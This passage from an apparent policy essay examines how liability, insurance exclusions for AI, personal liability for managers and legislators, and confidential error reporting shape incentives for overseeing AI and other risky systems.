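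The European Union dropped a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but it has extended its general rules on defective products to software. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims don't need to prove carelessness, and if technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but they exclude purely financial loss and discrimination. A benefit claimant would have to rely on other laws if a computer wrongly calculated that they owed money.

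### Insurers back away

Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many losses from AI because it didn't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little history of losses to work from and that AI can repeat one error many times. A faulty inspection system could approve thousands of defective products and lead to thousands of claims at once.

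Insurers such as AIG, Chubb and Travelers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. That figure comes from filings with state regulators, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected wide adoption, but said this might not be known until customers renewed their policies.

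An insurance exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company then has to pay for its own mistakes. But it has to know about the exclusion and have enough money to pay. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, doubts that most companies know and says that most haven't bought separate AI policies. Like a Texas producer without a bond, a small company that can't pay escapes most of the cost of a disaster, and no insurer has a reason to inspect it.

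John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, but his concern is reasonable because customers and insurers may disagree about whether a loss that involved AI arose from it.

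New insurers are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. This resembles trucking, where the company that would pay for the damage also read the on-board computer. Nobody yet knows whether Harbor's approach will reduce harm or a small insurer could survive a large claim.

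Insurers also need data to set prices. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), the usual tests of an insurable risk include whether losses occur at random and whether insurers can estimate their likelihood and size. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, but businesses that merely use AI hardly appear in it. An insurer could learn little from it about the risk that, say, a hospital's software will wrongly refuse a patient.

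Even a well-informed insurer might not make its customers safer. Insurance creates moral hazard by moving losses from the customer to the insurer, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions more than offset that hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds both successes and failures. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers.

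Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to improve safety against catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because customers already punish companies for smaller failures. He would require the main AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, preferably one they owned jointly, and would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it owned alone. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, since it would share their losses. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

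### Managers who can lose their own money

When a court fines a company, its shareholders pay, and the manager who made the decision may lose nothing. Governments can instead put the manager's own wealth at risk. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied this in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), using banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, where bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law changed.

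Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among the bankers who had gained the most protection, those with rich wives. Bankers who married later were presumably younger, which might have made them bolder, but age doesn't easily explain why the effect was strongest in that group.

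Modern rules usually put managers' pay at risk instead of their homes. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to reclaim bonuses from senior executives if the company corrects serious errors in its accounts and the bonuses would have been smaller under the corrected figures. This applies even to executives who did nothing wrong, and the company may not compensate them for the loss.

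Many companies had adopted similar rules voluntarily. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that executives at these companies manipulated accounting estimates less but changed real business decisions more to meet profit targets, for example by cutting research. Some of the harm therefore moved to behaviour the rules did not cover. If an AI system hurt strangers, the American rule would not apply unless the company's accounts were also wrong.

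Since 2016, Britain has held senior bankers personally responsible for particular parts of their bank. Each bank must record in advance who is responsible for what, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the system's supplier adequately. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million over the failure.

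Naming a manager beforehand makes it easier to trace responsibility for a failure, because the company can't choose whom to blame afterward. For this to improve oversight, the manager also needs the power to stop the project. Otherwise the manager becomes a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

The regime's effect on safety is uncertain. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but they were answering the body that supervises them. The regime also began at every bank on the same day, so there were no similar British banks outside it to compare.

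### Lawmakers who use what they legislate

Madison wanted legislators to live under their own laws, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 applied this idea to health insurance. An amendment proposed by Senator Charles Grassley allowed the government to offer members of Congress and their staff only plans created under the Act or sold through its new insurance exchanges.

Members of Congress do use an exchange, but on different terms from most other customers. In 2013 the government decided to keep paying most of their premiums, as other large employers do, and sent them to the part of Washington's exchange meant for small businesses. When temporary subsidies for people who bought their own cover expired at the end of 2025, many of them faced much higher premiums. Members, who had spent much of that autumn's shutdown arguing about those subsidies, lost nothing because the government was still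 contributing to their premiums.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the requirement changed how members voted or how well the exchanges worked. A comparison would be difficult because the requirement applied to all members at once. It may have taught them something about choosing a plan, but they bore very little of the cost that worried the public.

Congress tried a more direct threat in 2013, when it passed a law to withhold members' pay if their chamber didn't adopt a budget by 15 April. The Senate adopted its first budget in four years on 23 March. The timing suggests that the threat worked, although Senate leaders may have had other reasons to act. But the law didn't require the two chambers to agree on a budget, and they still hadn't when the government shut down that October.

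### When exposure makes things worse

People who fear blame may take precautions that protect only themselves. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured this among American doctors in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Soldiers on active duty can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but family members treated there can, and so can soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. When military hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere, Frakes and Gruber could compare treatment with and without the threat of a lawsuit. They estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. They describe the evidence as suggestive, but it implies that doctors provided some care mainly to protect themselves.

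An official who suffers when the AI decisions they approve go wrong might demand more paperwork or refuse every doubtful case. Exposing overseers to consequences improves decisions only if they suffer for excessive caution as well as for recklessness.

Fear of liability can also keep information from being recorded. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to computer break-ins for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Lawyers, often chosen by the victim's insurer, commonly directed the investigation and told technical experts not to write a final report, in case somebody used it in court. This left the company, and everyone else with the same weakness, with less to learn from. Heavy liability could give AI developers the same reason to leave their agents' mistakes undocumented.

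Overseers who bear the costs may also protect only themselves. Legislators' opposition to the draft, for example, faded once their own sons were too old for it. Similarly, a senior manager with a personal duty can move a dangerous project into a colleague's department.

The American aviation regulator deals with concealment by giving up some punishment in return for information. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't penalise them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. This lowers K for the pilot who reports and raises q for everyone, which is a good exchange when many people could make the same mistake and few would make it deliberately.
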